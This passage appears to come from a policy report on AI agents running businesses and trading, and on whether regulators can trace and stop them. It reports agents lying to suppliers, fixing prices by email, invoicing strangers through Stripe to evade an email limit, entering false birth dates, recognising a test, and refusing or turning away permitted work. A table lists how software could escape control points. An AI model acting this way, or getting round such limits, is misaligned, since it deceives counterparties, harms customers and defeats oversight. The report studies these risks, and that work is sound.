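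Newer models do not always do better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Fable placed small orders that did not qualify for wholesale prices. It also recognised the test and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It treated supplier closures and customer complaints as possible set-ups, and was partly right, because the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden closures. It is hard to tell from these results how Fable would run a real machine.

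### Real customers

In an early test with real customers in 2025, one of Anthropic's models ran a small shop in the company's office at a loss. On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a more ambitious test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models each started five businesses of their own design. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the conditions. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and its agent could create further agents to help. The rules prohibited unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

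| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before the cost of computing. Astra lost the least because it was the least active. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and requested human help 21 times. It also applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away customers it could have served. Fable found buyers for energy-code reports and same-day funeral programmes, but paid too much to reach them. The funeral business took $338 from two sales but lost $503, more than any other business. About 1.7% of clicks on Fable's advertisements led to a purchase, compared with around 4% for a typical business run by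 people.

Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence that agents cannot run a business. The low conversion rate is stronger evidence, though it is based on very few sales.

Andon Labs has run longer trials with physical shops. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Luna, which had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large orders the shop did not need. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) found an odd assortment of goods, far too many candles and no price tags.

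*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent at Andon Labs' café ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent in such businesses directs other agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics, while people do the physical work. Those people also notice when an order makes no sense. A company that only traded securities would have no such staff to notice its agents' mistakes.

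These results count against the more dramatic versions of Benedict's argument, at least for now. An organisation that has to support itself while evading several governments needs an income, and agents still struggle to earn one from real customers. But an AI-run company could disturb a market without making a profit, since its owner could fund it. Trading is probably easier for an agent than selling funeral programmes, because a trading agent does not have to find customers or persuade anyone to trust it, and it learns the price of each trade almost at once.

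### Longer tasks and harder judgements

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with answers that can be checked. It also found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 160 hours, a working month, around August 2027.

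The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. Because the horizon doubles so quickly, an error of that size would shift the date when it reaches a working month by only about four months either way.

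A larger uncertainty is whether the tasks resemble running a business. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers by rewarding it for getting them right. This is harder for decisions whose results are slow to appear or open to argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

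*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of tasks AI models can complete, based on METR's benchmark, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is growing.

In LoPucki's scenario, a company moves abroad ahead of a ban. It would have to judge which country to move to, whom to hire there and when to leave, with few chances to practise. Day-to-day trading is closer to the work at which models are improving fastest. Market authorities may therefore encounter agents that trade very well some time before they encounter any that can outmanoeuvre a government.

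### What agents do for money

An agent whose only goal is to make money may treat rules as obstacles. In August 2026, the startup Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as they could. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) records no revenue except $5 that one agent paid itself. Most of the agents chose to stay inactive for most of the time.

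Two of the other agents drew complaints. Qwen 3.8, a model made by Alibaba, set up a service that checked public software for faults. When its email provider limited how many messages it could send, it switched to sending invoices through the payments company Stripe, which emails customers itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive, then concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 sent hundreds of job seekers unwanted offers to rewrite their CVs, then also used Stripe invoices to get around its email limit. The company running the agents stopped both runs when it learned of the complaints, and cancelled the invoices.

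An earlier trial had a similar commercial result. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent that took over a small phone app for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

Each model had one run, and the instructions contained no rules, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. The email limit worked as its designers intended, but the agent used another channel instead. Other firms that rely on limits might have the same problem. For example, if a bank capped its agent's payments but let it issue invoices, sign contracts or open accounts, the agent might use those instead.

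The misconduct in Andon Labs' December test was milder. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, which it called "a false statement about identity". The explicit rules may have helped, but the models were also different, so it is unclear how much. An invented birth date matters little when opening an account on a website, but at a broker it would defeat the customer checks on which much of the case for existing duties depends.

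### Lying to suppliers

In the simulated vending business, several models lied to get better prices, although nobody had suggested it. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soft drink but told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. In another, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

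| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods without paying and sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games against other models |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
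| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never joined a cartel |

LoPucki predicted that software would be ruthless unless someone programmed it otherwise, and that ruthlessness would give it an advantage. Most of the models in the table behaved badly enough to support the first prediction. The second looks weaker, because the model that made the most money was also the honest one. However, five models are far too few to establish that honesty increases profit, and the simulation left out the risk of being sued by suppliers.

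Conduct also changed between model versions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. With the same instructions, a company that replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 would have an agent that stayed out of cartels, while a company that replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol, which costs about an eighth as much to run, would have an agent that lied. The FSB's concern about suppliers changing a model without adequate notice therefore applies to honesty as well as reliability.

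Fable's suspicions in the vending test are a reason to be cautious about all of these results. An agent that believes its suppliers are imaginary may lie more because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or behave better because it expects someone to read its messages. Researchers can check an agent's reasoning for signs of either, but the reasoning may be incomplete.

### Price-fixing by email

Andon Labs also runs a version of the test in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They wrote under human pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that they began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be neighbours.

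Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that the agents were buying bottles of water for $1.50 and that Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but did not report the scheme, on the grounds that Sol had been competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the agents' "management" and demanded a penalty. Management replied to all reports sent to its email address with the same message, which said that it had received the report and might or might not act, and it never took any action.

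Under competition law in most countries, an agreement between rivals on a minimum price is illegal even if one of them breaks it the next day. Opus 5 took part in such agreements in all six of its games. In four games in September, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, and Opus 5.5 considered colluding and rejected it about thirty times.

This improvement supports the view that developers can make agents obey the rules. It also gives some support to Delaware's approach, because agents that fix prices by email leave strong evidence. An official with access to their logs would find the offer, the acceptance and the price. Without the logs, the official would see only three machines with similar prices, which ordinary competition also produces.

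### Collusion without a message

Agents can also keep prices high without any agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw past prices and its own profits, chose a new price, and wrote notes for its future self. It was told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and could not contact its rival.

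Prices settled above the competitive level, but the wording of the instructions had a large effect on them. Prices were lower when the instructions reminded each agent that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. With another harmless-looking wording, prices came close to what a monopoly would charge. The agents' notes often included the aim of avoiding a price war.

The agents' task was easy by commercial standards, because there were only two firms, both used the same model, and customers' preferences never changed. A new seller or a fall in demand could break the pattern. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a more active market, where several buyers and sellers made offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. Pressure from authority figures also affected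 collusion, so an owner's instructions may influence it even if they never mention price.

The most relevant experiment for financial markets is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which simulated a market where a few traders know something about an asset's true value. Other participants, whom economists call noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. An informed trader who places a large order makes more money immediately, but the order moves the price and reveals what the trader knows. If all the informed traders hold back, they can share a larger profit.

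Each informed trader was a simple learning program that tried orders of different sizes and scored how well each worked. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate. They still learned, in two different ways, to limit their trading and earn more than they would have by competing.

The first was a form of punishment. When there was little noise, an unusually large price movement meant that one of the programs had probably traded too much. The others responded by trading aggressively, which removed that program's gain. Over many rounds, the programs learned that they made more money by trading less aggressively.

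The second way needed no monitoring. When noise was high, a large order sometimes made a heavy loss through bad luck. The program then gave large orders a low score and stopped trying them, so the score was never corrected, even though large orders were profitable on average. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they all made the same mistake. Dou and colleagues describe this as collusion through "artificial stupidity".

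In both cases prices contained less information and the market became less liquid, making it harder to trade without moving the price. Lower liquidity links collusion to market stability, because a fund that has to sell quickly then pushes the price down further.

The programs were much simpler than today's AI agents and learned over very many rounds in a market whose rules stayed the same. Real markets change too often for a program to learn slowly from live trading, although a firm could train one on simulated data first. The reasoning behind the experiment applies to real markets better than the size of the effect does. As with herding, a firm that tested only its own program would find no fault.

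This is a problem for the view that existing duties are enough, and it also limits what an investigator could learn from Delaware's logs. The logs would show a program that placed modest orders because modest orders had worked, but no proposal like Sol's offer of $2.15, and the investigator would then face the legal question of intent. The experiment most supports Allen's argument, since programs that learn in the same way can harm a market even when each one seems harmless.

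### From a few runs to thousands

Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs ran too few tests to show how often an agent would break the rules in ordinary business, and none of their tests involved trading securities. Even a low rate could matter if an agent does many tasks. An agent that completed 10,000 tasks a day and broke a rule in 1% of them would break rules 100 times a day, and the firm's controls would have to catch most of those violations.

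The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also means that a supervisor who knew only the developer of a firm's agent would know little about how the agent behaves. The register that Hadfield proposes would be more useful if it named the exact model and version.

Most of these tests involve one or a few agents. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents communicated and worked together during an evaluation in ways nobody had intended, which suggests that tests of single agents can miss important behaviour.

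### Do agents follow the crowd?

The evidence on herding is more encouraging. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated well-known laboratory experiments on herding, using language models in place of people.

In a typical experiment of this kind, an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100. Traders act one after another. Each sees the earlier trades and the current price, and gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Suppose the first trader gets a good hint and buys at $50, and the price rises to $70 to reflect that hint. The next trader gets a bad hint. The two hints cancel out, so the asset is again worth $50 on average, and the second trader should sell at $70. A trader who buys anyway because the price is rising is following the herd.

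Hansen and Lee found that AI agents made more rational decisions than people had in the original experiments. The agents relied mainly on their private information and paid less attention to the trend. More trading on AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles caused by people copying each other.

One important exception was that the agents could be led to herd in situations where it paid, when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit. Following others can be sensible if earlier traders know something that the price does not yet reflect. The owner of an AI-run trading company would very likely tell it to maximise profit. The agents were also not perfectly rational, as they showed some biases that they seem to have picked up from human writing.

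The experiment supports the sceptics who say that people herd more than AI agents do. It is weaker evidence against Danielsson and Uthemann's concern, which does not depend on agents copying each other. Each trader in the laboratory receives a separate hint. If 100 agents each receive a hint about an asset worth $100, about 70 hints will be right and 30 wrong, and agents that trust their own hints will disagree. If all 100 use the same model to read the same news report, they in effect share a single hint. They will probably all buy or all sell, and 30% of the time they will all be wrong. Researchers looking for imitation would find none, because no agent has copied another.

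The simulation that the Bank of England is running with its partners could address this more directly. The BIS's *Project Logos* puts agents based on language models in charge of investment portfolios in an artificial market and compares their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the agents interpret information, move money and respond to limits over time. The BIS also plans to study what causes agents to act alike, whether stress makes this worse and whether an intervention can change it. The project was still in progress in June 2026 and is due to produce a working prototype and a report.

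The results from an artificial market will depend on how much the researchers vary the funds in it. Real funds have different clients, debts and deadlines, and a simulation that left these out would exaggerate how alike the agents are. Using one model for every fund would also exaggerate this, unless real firms all used the same model. A useful test would give the funds realistic differences and run the same shock twice, once with one model running every fund and once with several. If the price fell much further with the single model, supervisors would have good reason to find out which models firms use. If the two falls were similar, supervisors would have more reason to look at borrowing and shared strategies.

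## Whether authorities can find and reach the people responsible

When an exchange sees suspicious orders from an AI-run company, its investigators start with the member firm that sent them. That firm is usually a broker, and its records show which customer placed the orders. If the customer is a company, the records should also name the people behind it. Investigators can check those names against company registers. If another company owns the first, they can trace its owners in the same way until they reach a person.

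### What a broker has to ask

US banks, securities brokers and futures brokers must verify the identity of anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account, and of one individual who controls it. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, sets out these duties.

Nobody owns 25% of a zero-member LLC, so it can answer the ownership question without naming anyone. So can LoPucki's two LLCs that own each other, or an ordinary company with five equal owners. The control question is harder to avoid because the company has to name a living person. A founder who truthfully answered that software was in charge could not complete the form, and a bank that followed the rule would refuse the account.

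A dishonest founder could hire someone just to be named as the person in control. The bank must verify that this person exists, but it can normally accept the customer's word that they are in control. Investigators would then have the name of a real person who might have known nothing about the trades.

A founder could also open the account honestly and leave the company later. American firms used to repeat the check each time a company opened another account. Since an order of 13 February 2026, they need to do so only at the first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures require it (Mayer Brown, 2026). The founder might therefore stay on file as the owner for years. The European Union is putting more emphasis on such changes. In guidelines published on 2 December, its Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) said it expects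 firms to notice when a customer's ownership changes (Abbott Pugh, 2026).

### The American register

Company registers could help investigators check what a broker was told, but American ones often do not. The congressional auditor's *Corporate Transparency* (GAO, 2026) found that most states ask for the names of officers, managers or members, who may not be the real owners. Congress tried to fill the gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required about 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN from January 2024.

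In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. About 20,000 foreign companies still had to report, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026) in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete the information Americans had already filed. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October to reverse the exemption and stop the deletion. The exemption remains in force while the case continues, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).

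The U.S. Treasury argues in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the rule burdened millions of law-abiding owners and that ending it does not compromise national security. Most small companies are not dangerous, but the exemption covers a shell company with a trading account as well as a family bakery. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to deal with the resulting risks, and the Treasury disagreed.

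The loss to investigators is hard to measure. GAO found that searches by the six federal agencies with pilot access had already fallen sharply in October 2024, five months before the exemption. FinCEN attributed the fall to lawsuits and changes to the programme as well as the exemption. The register also had no checks on what companies submitted, so a founder could have lied. Even so, investigators with one suspect could have searched for other companies that named the same person. Without the register, they have to ask banks and brokers. *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reported that banks had hoped to use the database for their own customer checks.

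The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the global standards against money laundering, published its evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. It rated the effectiveness of US ownership transparency "Low", as it had in 2016. In *FATF US evaluation 2026*, Pycraft (2026) reports that the country did well on nine of the eleven outcomes FATF assesses, and that its authorities can identify owners in complex investigations. The weakness is that information is scattered and slow to obtain. That is often acceptable in a fraud inquiry, but not when a supervisor is trying to find out who is selling during a crash.

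In 2024, FATF raised the US rating on Recommendation 24, its company ownership standard, to "largely compliant" (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The new evaluation lowered it to "partially compliant". The US has three years to complete a list of reforms, including giving federal authorities timely access to ownership information on domestic companies, but FATF cannot compel it to complete them.

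### Europe and the global standard

EU countries have had to keep ownership registers since a 2015 directive, and regulators, police and banks can use them. The argument in Europe is mostly about who else should have access. A 2018 directive opened the registers to the public, but the EU's Court of Justice struck that rule down in November 2022 as a violation of privacy. At least eight countries then closed their registers to the public, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). The court accepted that journalists and campaigners had a legitimate interest in the information, but many still struggle to get it.

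This matters less to a market regulator than the American exemption does, because the regulator keeps its access. It may still lose some tips from people who search public registers. In 2018, for example, campaigners used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the beneficiary of a large agricultural company.

Under FATF's standard, a bank that cannot find anyone who owns or controls a company should identify the company's senior manager instead. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, takes a similar approach, and AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards under Article 28(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2026) specify what information firms must collect. Both rules depend on the company having a manager. If a company has neither an identifiable owner nor a manager, a European bank could not complete its checks, and the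 law would normally require it to turn the company away.

### The company that said it had no human

On 1 May 2026 an AI agent called Manfred appeared to have overcome these obstacles. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reported that Manfred had applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an Employer Identification Number, which US businesses use for tax, and then opened an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. The report added that "no human signed the founding documents". Manfred's developer, Justice Conder of the startup ClawBank, called the result a "zero-human company".

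The evidence comes largely from the people and software involved. Claw Times (2026) traces the story to Conder's emailed statement to the news outlet CoinDesk that, "to the company's knowledge", no AI agent had done this before. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the incorporation as a claim. According to JBizNews, Manfred also mentioned the bank account in a manifesto published before the company was registered in Ohio. If that order is right, the account cannot have belonged to the Ohio company when the manifesto was published.

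The tax application is the best test of the claim. IRS Form SS-4 asks for the name and taxpayer number of a "responsible party", the person who ultimately owns or controls the business. This must be an individual unless the applicant is a government body. If Manfred's application did not name a human being, it was defective, and the tax number the company received is no evidence that the law accepts a company without people. The bank would also have had to identify an individual in control.

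So it may be true that no person typed the answers, but the answers can still identify people. For example, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced a commercial service, launched the same month, that lets an agent form an LLC and open an account for it through the financial technology company Meow. In *How to Open a Business Bank Account with an AI Agent*, Meow asks for government photo identification for each authorised signer and details of any beneficial owners. According to Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, the owner must pass an identity check before the agent files the papers with Delaware and the IRS, and the partner bank then reviews the application.

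Manfred is therefore better evidence that company paperwork is easy than that companies can be untraceable. Easy paperwork still matters because, even though the IRS issues each responsible party at most one employer identification number a day, a patient owner could have twenty companies in under three weeks, each with an account at a different broker.

### Who owns software that nobody claims

Some organisations might have no known owner. Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers and collects payments. It would keep running even if the record of who owned it disappeared. Fagan's main concern is tax. A program that prepared tax returns and had no known owner to tax could undercut competitors whose owners were taxed, which would give people a reason to hide their ownership of profitable software.

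Fagan would treat such software differently depending on whether anyone can trace it:

- **Traceable software** would belong to whoever owns the thing it came from. Property lawyers call this accession, and it is why a farmer who owns a cow also owns its calf. If an agent created another agent without instructions, the second would belong to the first one's owner. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody would own it.
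- **Untraceable software** on a server that only one person or firm uses would belong to that user. If it ran on a large cloud provider's computers, it would go to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it, under the old rule of first possession.

Where capturing the software would cost more than it was worth, governments or charities could offer a bounty.

The rule for traceable agents is useful to a market regulator because an owner could not avoid responsibility by saying that the agent that traded was a copy of a copy. First possession is less useful because it gives the regulator someone to supervise from then on but does not identify the person who profited earlier. A finder might also refuse software that carried $3 million in manipulation claims, but wiping out the claims would leave the victims with nothing. The original founder could also come back and claim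 the software as its finder.

Anyone taking custody would also need the keys, which software built to avoid capture would protect. A bounty might eventually get an abandoned newsletter into custody, but it would not stop a trading program the same afternoon.

### What happened when authorities pursued DAOs

Courts have already dealt with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) whose founders tried to hand control to a program and its users. These DAOs had human voters, so they are an imperfect guide to AI-run organisations, but no closer case has gone through the courts.

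The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) brought the clearest case. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner's company, bZeroX, offered software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, without the registration or customer checks that US law required. In August 2021 they transferred control of the software to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO.

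The DAO had no office to deliver the papers to, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge also told the CFTC to serve the two founders, as holders of the DAO's tokens. Nobody defended the case. In June 2023 the court ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" the CFTC could sue. It ordered the DAO to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and told it to close its website. When the CFTC announced the judgment, it did not report that the DAO had paid. The settlement with the two founders, whose identities were known, looks like the more dependable source of money.

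In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, users of the same software sued to hold the DAO's members liable after a hacker tricked a developer and stole about $55 million of cryptocurrency in November 2021. They argued that the DAO was a general partnership, in which every partner is liable for all the debts. In March 2023 a federal judge in California found this plausible enough to let the negligence claim continue against the founders and two investment firms alleged to hold voting tokens.

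A court ruled similarly in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* in November 2024. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO, which runs a service that earns rewards on cryptocurrency, and four of its large investors. The judge let the claims proceed against three of them, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the complaint alleged that they were actively involved in running the DAO. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint made no such allegations about it. Like the ruling in *Sarcuni*, this one decided only that the case could continue.

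People who want to avoid responsibility can be worse off if their organisation has no legal form. An LLC would have protected the token holders from the DAO's debts. Large investors are also easy to find and able to pay.

However, this reasoning applies only if there are people to find. A partnership needs at least two persons who carry on a business as co-owners. If a program held all the voting tokens, there would be no partners, and probably no association either. The only remaining claim would be the negligence claim against a founder that Bayern describes, and the claimant would first have to find the founder. The CFTC knew who had started Ooki because the founders had previously run an ordinary company.

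### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or stop the main contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The Treasury said that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money.

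Six users of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, challenged the US sanctions on it in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The law allowed the Treasury to block foreign "property", and the court held that unchangeable code was not property because nobody could own it, control it or prevent others from using it. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

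The ruling would help few AI-run organisations escape the law, because it was about code that anyone could use and no one could alter. An organisation that trades has to control its own money. If a wallet opens only with a secret key, no one without the key can use the money in it. That money looks much more like property than the code did, although a court might still have to decide whose it is. An AI agent that can change its strategy is also quite different from code that can't be altered.

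Prosecutors reached two of the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to 64 months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. The contracts kept working throughout because the developers could no longer turn them off.

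### Who can still cut off the software

The sanctions reduced but did not end use of Tornado Cash before the courts struck them down, largely because other businesses obeyed them. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze about $75,000 of its tokens held at Tornado Cash's addresses. GitHub removed the project's code, and companies that connect users to the Ethereum blockchain blocked requests to the service.

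An AI-run organisation abroad would depend on similar businesses, some of them probably within a regulator's reach.

| Point of control | What it can do | How software might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers and exchanges for shares or futures | Identify the customer, reject orders and freeze the account | Use a front company, or leave these markets |
| Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money | Identify the customer and block withdrawals | Use an exchange in a lax country, or stay in cryptocurrency |
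| Issuers of stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency | Freeze tokens in a particular wallet | Hold bitcoin, which has no issuer |
| Cloud providers | Shut down the servers and hand over billing records | Move to another provider or to private computers |
| AI model providers | Close the account through which the agent uses the model | Run an open-weight model |

Stablecoin issuers have shown that they can freeze tokens quickly. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million of its tokens that investigators had linked to a fraud and human trafficking ring in South-East Asia. It did not need to identify the owners first, because the freeze applied to the wallets. American agencies proposed in July 2026 that stablecoin issuers be required to have customer identification programmes, according to NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries*. An issuer knows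 who buys tokens from it directly, but it may not know who holds them after several transfers.

Regulators can rely less on cloud and model providers. These providers can stop an agent, but they do not know which customers are trading abusively unless a regulator tells them, and the regulator may have only a wallet address to give them. An organisation that used every escape in the table's last column would be very hard to stop, though it could not buy government bonds.

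### Enforcing the law abroad

More than 120 securities regulators have signed an IOSCO agreement to obtain trading, bank and ownership records for one another. A later version, which far fewer have joined, adds help with freezing assets and compelling people to give evidence. But a regulator can share only what its own country collects. If the British FCA traced an order to a Wyoming LLC, American regulators could ask the broker or bank for its file on the company, but they would have no federal register of domestic companies' owners to consult.

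Collecting a fine abroad is harder than collecting evidence there. Courts in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries have traditionally refused to enforce another state's penalties, so a regulator usually needs either money it can reach itself or a foreign authority willing to bring its own case.

Authorities can sometimes reach an organisation with no clear location if it wants access to a large market. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, had long declined to name a headquarters. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion, and its founder, Changpeng Zhao, travelled from the United Arab Emirates to plead guilty in Seattle. Binance wanted to keep doing business with people and banks that the United States could influence. An AI-run organisation that planned to stay in business might cooperate for the same reason. One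 designed to make a quick profit and disappear would lack that incentive, and it would have no founder who wanted to travel freely.

### Would strict rules send companies offshore?

Some companies leave when disclosure rules tighten. Transparency International EU reports that in 2020, the year after Luxembourg set up its public ownership register, company deregistrations there exceeded new registrations for the first time in the country's history. The timing suggests that secrecy was part of Luxembourg's appeal, although 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic. AI-run companies might leave more readily, since they have no staff or offices to move.

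This supports Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's warning that tough rules would push AI-run companies elsewhere, and LoPucki's doubts about a ban by one country. But a company that registers elsewhere may still want to trade in the same market, where regulators can set conditions. Since 2018, EU investment firms have had to obtain an identification code, the Legal Entity Identifier, from a corporate client before making reportable trades for it. The rule applies to companies from Delaware or Dubai as well as those from Paris. The code identifies the company and, in many cases, its parent companies, but not the human owner. Regulators could extend the requirement to include a verified person without asking any other country to change its company law.

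A rule like that would barely reach cryptocurrency markets that have no intermediary, and it would probably push some activity into them. Whether the rule would still be worthwhile would depend on how closely those markets were tied to banks.

The United States may also serve as an offshore haven. After the August rule, an owner who wants to stay out of a government register can form an American LLC for a small fee. New York has its own ownership disclosure law for LLCs, but it took effect with a narrower scope than legislators first intended, according to Pillsbury (2026). A European ban on ownerless companies could therefore send founders to the United States, whose markets regulators most want to protect.

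### How exposed each kind of organisation is

Authorities can sometimes identify the person responsible but not reach them, or reach the money without knowing who controls it. A known owner may live in a country that refuses to cooperate, and an anonymous trader may keep all its money at a broker in Chicago, within reach of US authorities.

| Degree of AI control | Identifying a responsible person | Enforcing across borders |
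|---|---|---|
| A regulated firm uses agents | Low exposure. The licence and the managers' names are on file. | Low. The firm has capital and a supervisor at home, and wants to keep its licence. |
| An agent manages a company that people own | Moderate. A broker should have a name, but it may be a front, and one owner may have many companies. | Moderate. It depends on where the owner and the money are. |
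| A legal entity has no human member | High. An honest application should fail, so any name on file is likely to be false or out of date. | Moderate to high. Authorities can freeze a local account, but have nobody to pursue abroad. |
| Software holds assets with no legal entity | Very high, unless the founder left a trail or people hold the votes. | Very high, except where the software uses a licensed exchange, a stablecoin or a cooperative provider. |

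The ratings for the last two are judgements about types of organisation that have barely been tried. They also concern finding someone to hold responsible, which takes longer than stopping the trading. A broker can block an account in minutes without knowing who is behind it. If the name on the account is false, the regulator may still contain the damage but have nobody to punish.

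## Whether penalties deter an organisation run by AI

Even if the authorities find the company behind a manipulation and win in court, the fine will deter other companies only if it makes the scheme unprofitable on average. That depends on how often the authorities catch offenders and how much an offender has to lose.

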